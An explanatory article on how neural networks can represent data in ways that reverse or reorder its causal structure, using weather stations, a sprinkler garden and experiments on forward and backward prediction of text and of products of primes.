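# When neural networks represent the world in ways that do not follow its causal structure

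## Causal structure in the world and inside a neural network

A neural network is a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable settings, called weights. Training changes the weights little by little until the function is good at predicting its data, such as the next word of a text, the digit in a photograph, or the next position of a planet. Between input and output, the network computes long lists of intermediate numbers, called activations, and the patterns in them make up its internal representation of the data. The process that generated the data, in the world or in a simulation, has a causal structure, meaning that some quantities in it determine others and not the other way round. Training for good predictions does not require the network's representation to follow this structure, and in several of the networks that researchers have examined most closely, the representation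 does not follow it.

Comparing causal structure in the world and inside a neural network requires a definition of "cause". The usual definition in machine learning is based on intervention, which means setting a variable's value from outside so that its usual causes no longer affect it. In *From Statistical to Causal Learning*, Schölkopf and von Kügelgen (2022) say that X has a causal effect on Y if there are two values of X such that setting X to one gives Y a different distribution than setting X to the other. *Distinguishing cause from effect using observational data* (2014) gives a simple example using the altitude and temperature of weather stations. Higher places are colder, by roughly one degree Celsius per hundred meters. Lifting a thermometer with a balloon lowers its reading, but heating the ground at a station doesn't change the station's altitude, so altitude is the cause and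 temperature is the effect.

### One distribution, two factorizations

The probabilities alone do not record that difference. Write *a* for altitude and *t* for temperature, and read the bar as "given". Then

p(a, t) = p(a) p(t | a) = p(t) p(a | t)

The joint probability of an altitude a and a temperature t can be factorized, or written as a product of simpler probabilities, in two ways. The product p(a) p(t | a) follows the order in which the data are generated, first the altitude and then the temperature at that altitude. The product p(t) p(a | t) goes from effect to cause. The two products are equal by the definition of conditional probability, whatever the variables are.

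Suppose, for example, that a quarter of all stations are high, and that four fifths of the high stations and one fifth of the low ones are cold. Then 20% of stations are high and cold, 15% are low and cold, and 35% are cold in all. If we start from temperature instead, 57% of the cold stations are high (20 out of 35), as are about 8% of the warm ones (5 out of 65). Multiplying 35% by 57% gives 20% again, and the other combinations also match. A network that had learned one factorization would assign each observation the same probability as a network that had learned the other, so both would get the same training score. More data of the same kind would not help to tell them apart.

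An intervention distinguishes the two factorizations. Suppose we heat every station until it is warm. In the causal factorization, this replaces p(t | a) and leaves p(a) unchanged, so a quarter of the stations are still at high altitude. If someone treats the reversed factorization as a causal model, the same intervention replaces p(t), and the altitudes come from p(a | warm). The model then wrongly predicts that heating the stations reduces the share at high altitude to 8%.

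The factorizations also behave differently when the population shifts. If the weather service opens mountain stations until half of all stations are high, four fifths of the high stations are still cold, but the share of cold stations that are high rises from 57% to 80%. A model that uses p(a) and p(t | a) therefore has to relearn only p(a), while a model that uses p(t) and p(a | t) has to relearn both factors.

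*On Causal and Anticausal Learning* (Schölkopf, Janzing and colleagues, 2012) introduced the term "anticausal prediction" for predicting a cause from its effect, and pointed out how common this is. For example, when a person intends to write a 7, the intention drives the hand, which produces the image, and a digit classifier then infers the 7 from the image. The paper also showed that causal direction is hard to infer from two variables alone, because if the noise in a process can switch between arbitrarily different functions, either direction can account for any data. Extra assumptions can identify the direction. If the effect is some function of the cause plus independent noise, the data generally fit that form in only one direction, though a linear relation with Gaussian noise is an exception. With three or more variables, patterns of independence among them give further clues. Researchers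 can use these methods to look for the causal direction, but ordinary training for prediction is not designed to find it.

### The world's graph and the network's graph

A causal graph is a diagram with an arrow from each cause to its direct effects. The process that generates a network's training data has one, and so does the network, because it is a physical computation in which earlier activations cause later ones. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) write in *The Hydra Effect* that "the compute graph is the causal graph", but say they are not claiming that networks form causal models of their training data. In the language models they studied, which predict the next word or piece of a word, activations at a later position in the text never influence those at an earlier position. The network's architecture imposes this constraint regardless of what the text is about or what process wrote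 it.

The causal graph of the world is easy to confuse with the causal graph of the network. *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI* (Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum, 2019) explicitly distinguishes the two. Inside an algorithm, the inputs cause the output, even when the attribute being predicted may have caused the input features in the world. In the handwritten digit example, both graphs are correct, although the 7 causes the image in the world and the image causes the "7" activation in the network. Finding that "stroke" activations cause the "7" activation therefore provides no evidence about whether strokes cause sevens in the world.

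Janzing and colleagues also showed how this confusion leads to errors, using a function of two inputs that returns the first. In the data the two inputs are always equal, and each is 0 half the time and 1 half the time. One common method of dividing credit among inputs calculates the average output when only some of them are known. If it fills in the missing input with the values that usually accompany the known one, the second input receives half the credit because the inputs are correlated in the world, even though the function's output never depends on it. If the method instead fills in the missing input from its overall distribution, as an intervention would, the second input receives no credit.

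A single network can follow the world's causal order in one part of its computation and reverse it in another. *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn* (Li, Viégas and Wattenberg, 2025) discusses an older network that predicts the next character of Amazon reviews, in which one neuron tracked whether the review was positive or negative. When its discoverers fixed that neuron at one value, the network wrote positive text; at another value, it wrote negative text. The reviewer's mood causes the whole review, but in the network the text so far causes the neuron's value, which runs from effect to cause. The neuron then influences the characters that follow, which runs from cause to effect.

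Sometimes the graph of a network's computation matches the causal graph of the world. In *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (2021), Geiger, Lu and colleagues trained networks on pairs of sentences labeled by a known algorithm. The algorithm compares matching phrases and combines the results up a tree to produce a label such as "entailment" or "contradiction". The sentences cause the label, so a network that computes the label from the sentences already works from cause to effect. A network based on the language model BERT reached 88% accuracy, and parts of its computation matched the tree. A simpler network reached 46% and showed no such match.

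### Probes, interventions and world models

Researchers have a handful of tools for finding out what a network represents, and they answer different questions.

A probe is a small model, usually a linear one, that a researcher trains to read a chosen quantity from a network's activations. If a probe works on new inputs, it shows that the activations contain the information, but not that the network uses it. *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* includes a small network in which a probe finds information that, by construction, does not affect the output. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) examined trained image networks that count objects. In the last layer, probes read the count accurately from the activations at the objects' positions, but replacing those activations did not change the answer. In the middle layers, replacing the activations at those positions flipped the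 answer, even though probes recovered little from them.

An intervention on a network overwrites some activations during a run and lets the rest of the computation continue. If the output changes, the overwritten part affects it under the conditions tested. In *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) caution against concluding more than this. If changing a layer makes a language model refuse a request, the experimenter has found a way to change refusal on those prompts, but has not shown that this is the only mechanism of refusal or that it will hold on new kinds of prompt. A null result can also mislead. When McGrath and colleagues disabled an attention layer (a layer that moves information between positions in the text) in a model with seven billion weights, a later layer often partly compensated. An experimenter who looked only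 at the final answer could have concluded that the disabled layer did very little.

An interchange intervention is more targeted. It replaces part of the network's activation on one input with the value that the same part had on another input. Geiger and colleagues use the example of a network that adds three numbers. If one location in the network holds the sum of the first two, then copying the activation there from a run on 4, 5, 6 into a run on 1, 2, 3 should change the output from 6 to 4 + 5 + 3 = 12. A location holding the sum of the *last* two numbers would also give 12 (1 + 5 + 6), so this pair of inputs can't distinguish the two hypotheses. Copying from a run on 7, 0, 0 can, because the first hypothesis predicts 10 and the second predicts 1. Geiger and colleagues therefore require the network's output to match the hypothesis's prediction for all pairs of inputs. When the test succeeds,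 it establishes that a location carries a particular quantity and that the later computation uses it as that quantity.

Such experiments test for causal abstraction. A simple algorithm is a causal abstraction of a network if its variables can be matched to parts of the network so that interventions on the variables and on the corresponding parts have corresponding effects. The algorithm is then a faithful simplification of how the network gets from input to output, though for large networks the match is normally approximate. Causal abstraction is unusually easy to test in neural networks. *Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2023) notes that anyone can measure and manipulate every small part of a neural network, which nobody can do with the weather or an economy. But the relation is only between the algorithm and the network, so an algorithm can pass every one of these tests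 and correspond to nothing in the process that produced the data.

A world model is an internal state that tracks the state of the process generating the data and that the network uses to make its predictions. A network can track the state of that process without using it to make predictions. Li and colleagues describe a network with a perfectly good model of the world in one half of its activations and an output that depends only on the other half. They call a model "causal" only when it affects the output, and they propose further tests to exclude trivial cases. Even when a world model passes these tests, that does not show how the network computed it. The network can represent a board position or a mood correctly but compute it through steps that differ from the events that produced it in the world.

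### Three kinds of mismatch, and why they can be convenient

In the clearest mismatch, the network reverses the causal direction and computes causes from their effects, as the digit classifier does. Only this mismatch should be called "anti-causal". Probes detect it poorly. A probe for the cause will succeed because the network has inferred the cause, and the researcher may take that success as a sign that the network follows the causal structure.

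A network can also compute a result in a different order from the one in which the world produces it, without any arrow running from effect to cause. Suppose a process in the world adds *x* to *y* and then adds *z*, while the network adds *y* to *z* and then adds *x*. The totals always agree, and in both cases the numbers produce the total. But the partial sums differ, and the network's partial sum, *y* + *z*, never existed in the process. The swap with 7, 0, 0 would reveal this difference.

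In the remaining mismatch, the variables a network represents are not the causal ones. Schölkopf and von Kügelgen illustrate this with two genes whose activity has the same strong correlation with some trait. Gene A causes the trait, so knocking it out weakens the trait. Gene B only shares a common cause with the trait, so knocking it out has no effect on the trait. Either gene can be used to predict the trait in undisturbed organisms, but a network that tracks B is tracking something real that has no influence on what it predicts.

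*When Do Neural Networks Learn World Models?* (Zhang, Chen and Chen, 2025) starts from the known result that observations alone cannot identify the hidden variables of the process that generated the data. If we transform the true variables into independent, normally distributed ones, rotate these by any angle, and undo the transformation, the new variables have the same distribution as the true ones and fit the observations equally well. So if a network learns some variables rather than others, this must be partly because of its inductive bias, its tendency to prefer some solutions over others that fit the same data.

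A representation favored by such a bias can be "convenient" in at least three ways. It may need fewer dimensions, as when a network keeps the sum of two numbers instead of the numbers themselves. It may need fewer steps, which matters to a network with a fixed number of layers. For example, adding eight numbers one after another takes seven steps, but adding them in pairs, then adding the sums in pairs until one remains, takes three. It may also be easier to learn.

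Zhang and colleagues define ease in a way that can be calculated. They treat all variables as strings of bits, write each function as a sum of products of bits, and take the size of the largest product as the function's complexity. For a solution that goes through an intermediate representation, they add the complexities of both stages. They prove that on a single task, the direct solution is never more complex than the one that first recovers the hidden variables. With many tasks, recovering the hidden variables can lower the total complexity, because the tasks can all use the same recovered variables. It does so whenever using these variables reduces the complexity of the tasks by a total of more than the square of the number of hidden bits. The theorem assumes a learner that minimizes exactly this measure of complexity, which real training does only roughly. Still, it gives a reason why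 a network with one narrow task might skip the causal variables while a network with many tasks finds them.

Predicting an effect from its cause can also be easier than predicting the cause from the effect. In an example from Schölkopf and colleagues, the effect is the cause plus some noise, and the cause and noise are each spread evenly over a range. The best prediction of the effect from the cause is a straight line. If the noise has the narrower range, the best prediction of the cause from the effect is a line that bends near both ends, because the limits on the cause rule out some of its possible values there. The position of the bends depends on how the causes are distributed.

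## Inferring rain from wet ground with a reversed causal model

The altitude and temperature example has one cause and one effect. When an effect has two causes, reversing the model takes more than reversing the arrows, because observing the effect makes the causes depend on each other. The textbook example is a garden with a sprinkler.

Suppose that it rains on 20% of days, that a timer runs the sprinkler on 30% of days regardless of the weather, and that the ground is wet exactly when at least one of the two has happened. Out of 100 typical days, 6 have both rain and the sprinkler (0.2 × 0.3 = 0.06), 14 have rain alone, 24 have the sprinkler alone, and 56 have neither. So the ground is wet on 44 days:

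P(wet) = 1 − 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.44

It rained on 20 of those 44 days. Bayes' theorem gives the same answer:

P(rain | wet) = P(wet | rain) P(rain) / P(wet) = 1 × 0.2 / 0.44 ≈ 0.45

Seeing wet ground therefore more than doubles the probability of rain. If we also learn that the sprinkler ran, the probability returns to its original value. The sprinkler ran on 30 days, the ground was wet on all of them, and it rained on 6, so P(rain | wet, sprinkler) = 6/30 = 0.2. If we learn instead that the sprinkler was off, only rain can explain the wet ground, so P(rain | wet, no sprinkler) = 1.

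The drop from 0.45 to 0.2 is an example of "explaining away", in which confirming one cause of an event makes the other causes less probable. Wellman and Henrion (1993) point out in *Explaining 'explaining away'* that the opposite can also happen. Suppose two medicines are harmless separately but dangerous together. If a patient falls ill and we learn that they took one of them, it becomes more likely that they took the other.

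### Six table entries or seven

The causal model of the garden has two arrows, from rain to wet ground and from the sprinkler to wet ground. If we only turn these around, the model has arrows from wet ground to rain and from wet ground to the sprinkler, and it treats rain and the sprinkler as independent on wet days. It would then claim that neither had happened on 0.55 × 0.32, or 17%, of wet days, which is impossible. The reversed model needs a third arrow, from sprinkler to rain, even though neither affects the other in the garden. This arrow adds an entry to the tables:

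| Causal model | Reversed model |
|---|---|
| P(rain) = 0.2 | P(wet) = 0.44 |
| P(sprinkler) = 0.3 | P(sprinkler), if wet = 0.68 |
| P(wet), if rain and sprinkler = 1 | P(sprinkler), if dry = 0 |
| P(wet), if rain only = 1 | P(rain), if wet and sprinkler = 0.2 |
| P(wet), if sprinkler only = 1 | P(rain), if wet and no sprinkler = 1 |
| P(wet), if neither = 0 | P(rain), if dry and no sprinkler = 0 |
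| | P(rain), if dry and sprinkler: any value, since this never happens |

The last entry would matter if the sprinkler sometimes missed the ground. The difference grows in larger models. Lecture slides on MIT OpenCourseWare give the example of a burglar alarm that an earthquake can also set off, and two neighbors who may phone when they hear it. The causal model needs 10 table entries. Reversing it requires adding two arrows, one between the neighbors and one between the burglary and the earthquake, which brings the total to 13 entries.

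As with altitude and temperature, the two models give the same probabilities until someone intervenes, here by wetting the ground with a hose. In the causal model, this replaces only the table for wet ground, so the probability of rain stays at 0.2. If we read the reversed model as a causal one, the hose replaces only P(wet). The probability that the sprinkler is on becomes 0.68, and the probability of rain becomes 0.68 × 0.2 + 0.32 × 1 ≈ 0.45, which wrongly implies that hosing the ground makes rain more likely. The reversed model is also wrong about switching on the sprinkler by hand. It has no arrow from the sprinkler to the ground, so P(wet) stays at 0.44 even with the sprinkler running.

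### Testing a network that computes the reversed model

A hypothetical neural network monitors this garden. Its inputs are a photograph of the ground and, on some days, a reading from the sprinkler's water meter. One layer computes an activation *w*, which is 1 for wet ground and 0 for dry ground. The next layer computes *s*, the probability that the sprinkler ran. With a meter reading, *s* is 1 if the sprinkler ran and 0 if it didn't. Without one, *s* is 0.68 if the ground is wet and 0 if it is dry. A third layer computes *r*, the probability of rain, which is 0 on dry ground and 1 − 0.8*s* on wet ground. This formula gives 0.2, 0.45 and 1 in the three cases above, so the network's answers are as good as its inputs allow. The network outputs *w*, *s* and *r*.

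A researcher now trains a probe to detect rain from *r*, using days with a meter reading. The probe is right on 94 days out of 100 and misses only the 6 days on which it rained while the sprinkler ran. (Always answering "no rain" would be right on 80.) The researcher can conclude that the activations contain information about rain, but not how the network computed *r*. A different network could run a causal model forwards. It would go through all four combinations of rain and sprinkler, work out what the ground would look like in each case, discard the combinations that don't match the photograph, and add up the probabilities of the rest. It would arrive at the same *r*, so the probe would be right on the same 94 days.

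Interchange interventions can show that the network computes rain from wet ground. On a dry day without a meter reading, *w*, *s* and *r* are all 0. If we copy in the value of *w* from a wet day, the later layers compute *s* = 0.68 and *r* = 0.45. If we instead copy in *r* from a day when rain was certain, the rain output rises to 1, while *w* and *s* stay at 0. The network then outputs certain rain on dry ground, which never occurs in the garden.

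In the garden, rain wets the ground, and wetting the ground does not cause rain. In the network, changing "wet" changes "rain", but not the reverse. An algorithm that goes from wet to sprinkler to rain will therefore pass every interchange test on this network, while the causal model, treated as an algorithm, will fail.

These tests justify the conclusion that the network computes the probability of rain from the state of the ground and the sprinkler, but not any conclusion about what causes rain. They also don't show that the network is wrong about the garden. Copying in a new *w* has the same effect as giving the network different evidence, and 0.45 is the right probability of rain for someone who sees wet ground and knows nothing about the sprinkler.

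The network gives the wrong answer if someone wets the ground with a hose. The photograph shows wet ground, the meter shows that the sprinkler was off, and the network outputs that rain is certain, when the true probability is 0.2. A causal model would make the same mistake unless it was changed to account for the hose. Anyone who knows about the hose can make that change by replacing one table, but this network has no input or activation that represents someone wetting the ground.

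### Amortized inference

The network that tries every combination of causes has four to check when there are two possible causes, but more than a billion when there are 30, and it has to start again for each new photograph. People build reversed models to avoid this search. In this approach, called amortized inference, they train a network to map observations directly to probable causes. Training takes a lot of computation, but that computation is spread over all the later uses.

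In *Learning Stochastic Inverses*, Stuhlmüller, Taylor and Goodman (2013) note that people recognize words and scenes within a few hundred milliseconds, only long enough for a single pass from the evidence to an interpretation. They propose learning a reversed factorization in which the observations come first and have no parents. Each remaining factor is a "stochastic inverse", a probability distribution for one hidden variable given some of the variables before it. In the garden, we start from wet ground, draw "sprinkler on" with probability 0.68, and then draw "rain" with probability 0.2 if the sprinkler was on and 1 if it was off. Each run gives one possible explanation of the wet ground, and over many runs the frequency of each explanation approaches its probability given wet ground.

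One can learn these inverses by running the causal model forwards many times and counting, without applying Bayes' theorem. In 1,000 simulated days, the ground will be wet on about 440, and the sprinkler will have run on about 300 of those, which gives the 0.68. Stuhlmüller and colleagues prove that such counts converge to the correct values. They also prove that explanations of one observation can be used to train inverses for others, because each factor depends only on its parents in the reversed graph.

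Before the counts have converged, the inverses give biased answers. Stuhlmüller and colleagues therefore use them only to propose explanations, and accept each proposal with a probability that depends on the original causal model. They tried this method on a network of 120 two-valued variables, 15 of them observed. They trained the inverses on approximate explanations of ten sets of observations and tested them on another set. The inverses could propose new values for up to 20 variables at once. With little training, the method worked worse than the standard one of changing one variable at a time, because most of the proposals were rejected. With more training, it reached accurate answers faster. On 216 networks from a 2008 competition, the inverses often helped, but the results varied by type of network. Good training examples were hard to obtain for networks with many deterministic links.

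### Inverting a graph without losing dependencies

A reversed model is only useful if it has the right arrows. *Faithful Inversion of Generative Models for Effective Amortized Inference* (Webb, Goliński and colleagues, 2017) shows that the usual shortcut, flipping every arrow and then connecting any variables that share an effect, can fail. The shortcut works for the garden, where it adds the arrow between sprinkler and rain. It fails on one of the paper's counterexamples, relabeled here as weather, in which a storm causes rain and wind, the rain wets the ground, and the wind bends the trees. No two variables share an effect, so the shortcut flips the arrows without connecting rain and wind. The resulting model infers rain from the ground, wind from the trees, and the storm from rain and wind.

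The flipped model loses information, because bent trees are evidence of a storm and therefore also of rain, but the model's factor for rain receives only the state of the ground as input. Even an arbitrarily large neural network, trained forever, could not take the trees into account in this factor. The flipped model also samples rain and wind independently given the state of the ground and the trees, although in the world they tend to occur together.

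Webb and colleagues attribute the shortcut to Stuhlmüller and colleagues, but the algorithm in *Learning Stochastic Inverses* is stricter. It chooses parents for each new variable so that, given those parents, the variable is independent of all the other earlier ones. In the storm example, this would keep the dependencies that the shortcut misses.

An inverse is "faithful" if it doesn't treat any variables as independent that are dependent in the original model. Connecting everything to everything is always faithful, but it throws away what the original model says about which variables are independent. Webb and colleagues therefore look for inverses that are also minimal, so that removing any single arrow would make them unfaithful. Their algorithm works as follows:

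1. Remove the arrowheads from the original graph, and link any two variables that share an effect.
2. Choose a hidden variable whose hidden causes have all been crossed off. If there are several, take the one that requires the fewest new links in the next step.
3. Link all its remaining neighbors to one another, make them its parents in the inverse, and cross it off.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until every hidden variable has been crossed off.

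In the garden example, the first step links rain and the sprinkler. Crossing off rain makes the ground and the sprinkler its parents, and crossing off the sprinkler makes the ground its only parent. This gives the reversed model in the table above. In the storm example, the algorithm crosses off the storm first, which links rain and wind. It then crosses off rain, whose parents become the ground and wind, and finally wind, whose parents become the ground and the trees. The trees can now influence the inferred rain through the wind. The new links are needed because crossing off a variable corresponds to summing over its possible values, which makes its neighbors depend directly on one another.

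The algorithm can also start at the other end, with hidden variables that have no hidden effects. In the storm example, the resulting inverse infers the storm from the ground and the trees, then rain from the storm and the ground, and wind from the storm and the trees. The first step is anti-causal because it goes from the observations to the storm, but the inverse then follows the causal order from the storm to rain and wind. A network that infers causes from effects can therefore still perform some of its internal steps in causal order.

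Webb and colleagues tested their inverses in several settings, including a variational autoencoder, in which one network generates images from hidden variables and another infers the hidden variables from images. They trained it on handwritten digits with 30 hidden variables, using either a faithful inference network or one with flipped arrows, which treats the 30 variables as independent given the image. The version with the faithful network modeled the digits better at all ten sizes they tried. Making the inference network larger brought the faithful version closer to the best score its image generator allowed, while the flipped version fell further behind.

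Webb and colleagues also used a tree of 31 variables with 16 observed, for which the exact answer can be calculated. The inference networks all had about 160,000 weights. Only the faithful ones could recover the exact answer, because missing arrows limit what an inverse can represent. Among the faithful networks, those with fewer arrows learned faster. When Webb and colleagues added 12 or 16 unnecessary arrows to a minimal inverse of a smaller tree, it learned more slowly and ended up with worse answers.

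The researchers chose the arrows in these experiments, whereas an ordinary network has to learn which inputs matter for which outputs. The result about missing arrows still applies to ordinary networks that output a separate probability for each cause. Such a network can output 0.45 for rain and 0.68 for the sprinkler, but you can't tell from these numbers that at least one of the two must have happened.

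### Guessing backwards and checking forwards

Like the reversed model of the weather stations, an amortized network goes out of date when conditions change. If the climate becomes wetter and it rains on half of all days, the probability of rain given wet ground rises from 0.45 to 0.77, or from 0.2 to 0.5 when the sprinkler is also on. The monitoring network's formula, 1 − 0.8*s*, is wrong in both cases.

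In *Generalization in anti-causal learning*, Kilbertus, Parascandolo and Schölkopf (2018) argue that this is a general weakness of learning to predict causes from effects. A causal mechanism, such as a law of physics, usually keeps working when its inputs change, so a network that has learned the mechanism may generalize to inputs unlike its training data. They see no similar reason to expect a network that has learned the inverse to generalize this way. Inverses can also be much harder to compute than the functions they invert. For example, recovering two primes from their product is much harder than multiplying them. Researchers have measured how such differences affect a network's training.

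Kilbertus and colleagues suggest using anti-causal networks to supply good guesses and causal models to test them, which is also how Stuhlmüller and colleagues used their inverses. If there are finitely many possible causes and the causal model is exact and deterministic, we can try the causes one by one until one produces the observed effect or none are left. To classify a picture of a cat, for example, we could render every object in a large library from every angle until one rendering matches. A feedforward network can't run this search because its fixed number of layers limits it to a fixed number of steps. A network that can repeat its computation could do so in principle.

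The argument is weaker for the garden than for the cat. Three combinations of rain and sprinkler produce the same wet ground, so a search that stops at the first match may find "sprinkler only" on a day when it rained. To get 0.45, we have to find all the matches and weight them by their probabilities, which change with the climate even if the causal mechanism does not. Also, the limit on steps applies only to a single pass through the network. A language model that writes out its reasoning runs the network again for every word or piece of a word, so it can try several possibilities and check them.

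Kilbertus and colleagues relied on published experiments and ran none of their own. They give reasons why anti-causal learning often works well in practice. Some inverses are easy to compute, and people often want only a coarse property of the cause, such as which digit someone meant to write rather than the full state of the writer's brain. Even a complicated inverse can be learned well enough when new data come from the same distribution as the training data. If they are right, failures should occur mainly when conditions change.

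### Does the causal direction compress better?

One objection to the idea that reversed models are convenient is that they can be larger than causal ones. The reversed models of the garden and the burglar alarm both needed more table entries. If learning is a kind of compression, we might expect a network under pressure to form a compact model to find the causal direction without being given it.

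Janzing and Schölkopf (2008), in *Causal inference using the algorithmic Markov condition*, made a version of this idea precise. They measure the complexity of a distribution by the length of the shortest computer program that computes it, its Kolmogorov complexity, written K. They propose accepting a causal model only if the shortest description of the whole joint distribution consists of the shortest descriptions of its factors, one after another. For one cause and one effect, this implies

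K(P(cause)) + K(P(effect | cause)) ≤ K(P(effect)) + K(P(cause | effect))

up to a constant that does not depend on the distributions.

The reason is that the factors in the wrong direction usually repeat information. In one of Janzing and Schölkopf's examples, a fair coin decides which of two bell curves a measurement comes from. Describing the cause takes almost no information, and describing the effect given the cause takes three numbers, for the position, separation and width of the curves. In the other direction, we need the same three numbers to describe the measurements, and combinations of them again to describe how the coin depends on the measurement. The reversed garden model is redundant in the same way. If rain and the sprinkler are independent, its 0.44 and 0.68 already determine its 0.2. If we changed this 0.2 to 0.5 and left the rest alone, rain and the sprinkler would no longer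 be independent.

The advantage of the causal direction has limits. Janzing and Schölkopf prove that the total complexities in the two directions differ by at most a factor of two. Marx and Vreeken (2021), in *Formally Justifying MDL-based Inference of Cause and Effect*, note that the inequality favoring the causal direction assumes that the mechanism is independent of the distribution of its inputs and that there is no hidden common cause. The linear Gaussian case is an exception here too. Wendong, Buchholz and Schölkopf (2025), in *Algorithmic causal structure emerging through compression*, show that the original proposal can reject the true direction. If the cause and the noise in the mechanism happen to have the same variance, the two causal factors share a number, so their shortest joint description is shorter than their separate descriptions combined.

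Marx and Vreeken consider the total length of a message that first describes the model and then uses it to encode the data. On average, the data take the same number of bits in the causal and reversed directions, equal to the entropy of the joint distribution, so any savings come from a shorter description of the model. A neural network's usual training score counts only the bits for the data, so any preference for the causal direction would have to come from inductive bias.

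A strong bias toward short descriptions does not necessarily favor the causal model, because most networks don't have to describe the whole joint distribution. Suppose a network only has to give the probability of rain from the state of the ground. It needs two numbers, 0.45 for wet ground and 0 for dry, and it can look up the answer in one step. A network that used the causal model would have to store 0.2, 0.3 and the rule for wet ground, then compute the answer from them each time. The reversed solution is shorter and faster for this question. The compression argument applies to descriptions of everything that could happen in the garden, and it does not include the time needed to answer a question.

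The causal model becomes more attractive when a network must handle many situations, much as Zhang and colleagues found for many tasks. Suppose ten gardens differ only in how often it rains. The causal model needs a separate rain entry for each garden but can share its other five entries, for a total of 15. The reversed model can share four entries, but its other three differ in every garden, so it needs 34. The causal model can also adapt faster to an eleventh garden, because it has only one new entry to learn.

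Wendong and colleagues build a theory on this kind of sharing. They add the length of the model to the length of the data encoded with it, and show that for certain ways of encoding models, the shortest total favors mechanisms that can be reused across environments. The method isn't guaranteed to find the true causal model. In a simulation with five environments and ten data points in each, it selected fewer mechanisms than had generated the data. With unlimited data, the length of the model becomes negligible and the two directions tie again. Wendong and colleagues suggest that large language models may have to learn reusable causal mechanisms to compress so much varied text, but they leave open whether the models do.

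## Predicting text and products of primes forwards and backwards

Researchers can measure how much harder a reversed factorization is to learn by training the same kind of network twice, once on ordinary data and once on the same data written backwards. Papadopoulos, Wenger and Hongler did this with text and with products of prime numbers in *Arrows of Time for Large Language Models* (2024). They divided text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The forward network predicts each token from the tokens before it, and the backward network from the tokens after it.

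People mostly write and speak in order, and their earlier words influence their later ones, so predicting text forwards roughly follows the process that generated it. This is true whatever the text is about, even when it mentions an effect before its cause, as in "The ground was wet because it had rained."

### Why a perfect predictor has the same loss in both directions

The loss on a token is −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability the network assigned to that token. Loss is measured in nats, and the outcome of a fair coin flip has a loss of 0.69 nats. The total loss on a text is −ln of the product of its tokens' probabilities. As with altitude and temperature, the forward and backward factorizations give the same probability for the whole, so a perfect predictor has the same total loss in both directions.

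The loss on individual tokens can differ between the two directions, as Papadopoulos and colleagues show with the 81 lines of a multiplication table for the digits 1 to 9. In the line 3 × 4 = 12, a forward predictor has a loss of ln 9 ≈ 2.2 nats on each factor and zero on the product, about 4.4 in all. A backward predictor starts with the final 2. Since 12 of the 81 lines end in 2, its loss on that digit is ln(81/12) ≈ 1.9. Four of those 12 lines have the product 12, so the loss on the 1 is ln 3 ≈ 1.1. The second factor could now be 2, 3, 4 or 6, so the loss on the 4 is ln 4 ≈ 1.4. The first factor is determined by the other two numbers, so its loss is zero and the total is again about 4.4.

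Luo, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Probability Consistency in Large Language Models*, prove that a model predicting with the exact probabilities has the same total loss for any fixed order of the tokens, even a scrambled one. If networks trained on two different orders differ in total loss, one order must be harder to learn or to compute.

### A small forward advantage in every language tested

When both networks had 405 million weights and a context of 256 tokens, the backward network's loss was 0.76% higher in English (2.902 against 2.880 nats per token) and 2.65% higher in French. Papadopoulos and colleagues call this difference an "arrow of time". They found it in all 11 languages they tried, including Arabic and Hebrew, where "forward" still means the order in which people speak the words. Four training runs in Greek gave gaps of about 2.5%, with little variation.

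The gap grew with the size of the network. At 4.9 million weights, it was only 0.15% in French, and in English the backward network was slightly better. The gap also grew as the visible text increased from 16 tokens to 512, which suggests it depends on connections between distant parts of a text.

Luo and colleagues list the study by Papadopoulos and colleagues among several with flawed designs, partly because it retrained the tokenizer (the program that divides text into tokens) on reversed text. But Papadopoulos and colleagues retrained it only as a check, and their main comparisons used one tokenizer for both directions. Luo and colleagues then trained 27 networks on neuroscience papers under stricter rules. The forward networks still did slightly better than the backward ones, and the gap again widened with network size. Networks trained on scrambled text did far worse than either.

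*Reverse Modeling in Large Language Models* (2024), however, reports that models trained from scratch learn both directions equally well. A gap of one or two percent may be small enough to fit that description. In *Reversal Invariance*, Sahasrabudhe (2025) argues that the training objective is the same in both directions and predicts indistinguishable learning curves. But two problems with the same minimum loss can still differ in how easy they are to learn, and the measured curves do differ.

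### Products of primes

It is hard to say which calculations make a text more difficult to predict backwards. Papadopoulos and colleagues therefore built a data set around a calculation that they knew to be harder in reverse. Each string contains two different primes below 100,000, the smaller one first, and then their product with its digits reversed. After adding zeros to give every number a fixed length, 19 × 23 = 437 becomes

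00019 × 00023 ↔ 7340000000

The program that generates the data picks the primes and then multiplies them, so the backward network has to infer causes from their effect. There are about 46 million such pairs, all equally likely, and a perfect predictor therefore loses ln(46 million) ≈ 17.64 nats in either direction. Going forwards, it loses all of this on the primes, because they determine the product. Going backwards, it loses all of it on the product, because each product has only one pair of prime factors. The trained networks had 405 million weights (losses in nats, rounded):

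| | Smaller prime | Larger prime | Product | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect predictor, forwards | 8.98 | 8.67 | 0 | 17.64 |
| Trained network, forwards | 8.98 | 8.67 | 4.55 | 22.20 |
| Perfect predictor, backwards | 0 | 0 | 17.64 | 17.64 |
| Trained network, backwards | 0.02 | 8.41 | 21.56 | 29.99 |

(The paper gives the last total as 30.2, which differs slightly from the sum of its own figures.)

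The forward network predicted the primes as well as possible but lost 4.55 nats on the product because it had learned to multiply only imperfectly. The backward network lost 3.92 nats more than necessary on the product because it had not learned which ten-digit numbers are products of two such primes. It then lost 8.41 nats on the larger prime. Ignoring the product entirely would have given a loss of 8.98 nats, so the network gained only 0.57 nats from the product, less than one bit. Given both the product and the larger prime, it predicted the smaller prime almost perfectly, which only requires division.

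Papadopoulos and colleagues connect this result to the belief that factoring is computationally hard. That belief is about how fast the work grows as numbers get very long, and the experiment doesn't depend on it. A short program can factor a ten-digit product in a fraction of a second by dividing it by each of the 9,592 primes below 100,000 until one leaves no remainder. The network has to achieve the same result with 24 layers and a few filler tokens that give it extra room to compute, and training did not find weights that do this. Papadopoulos and colleagues suspect that a network of reasonable size could not represent the solution, but the losses alone are not enough to tell whether such weights exist.

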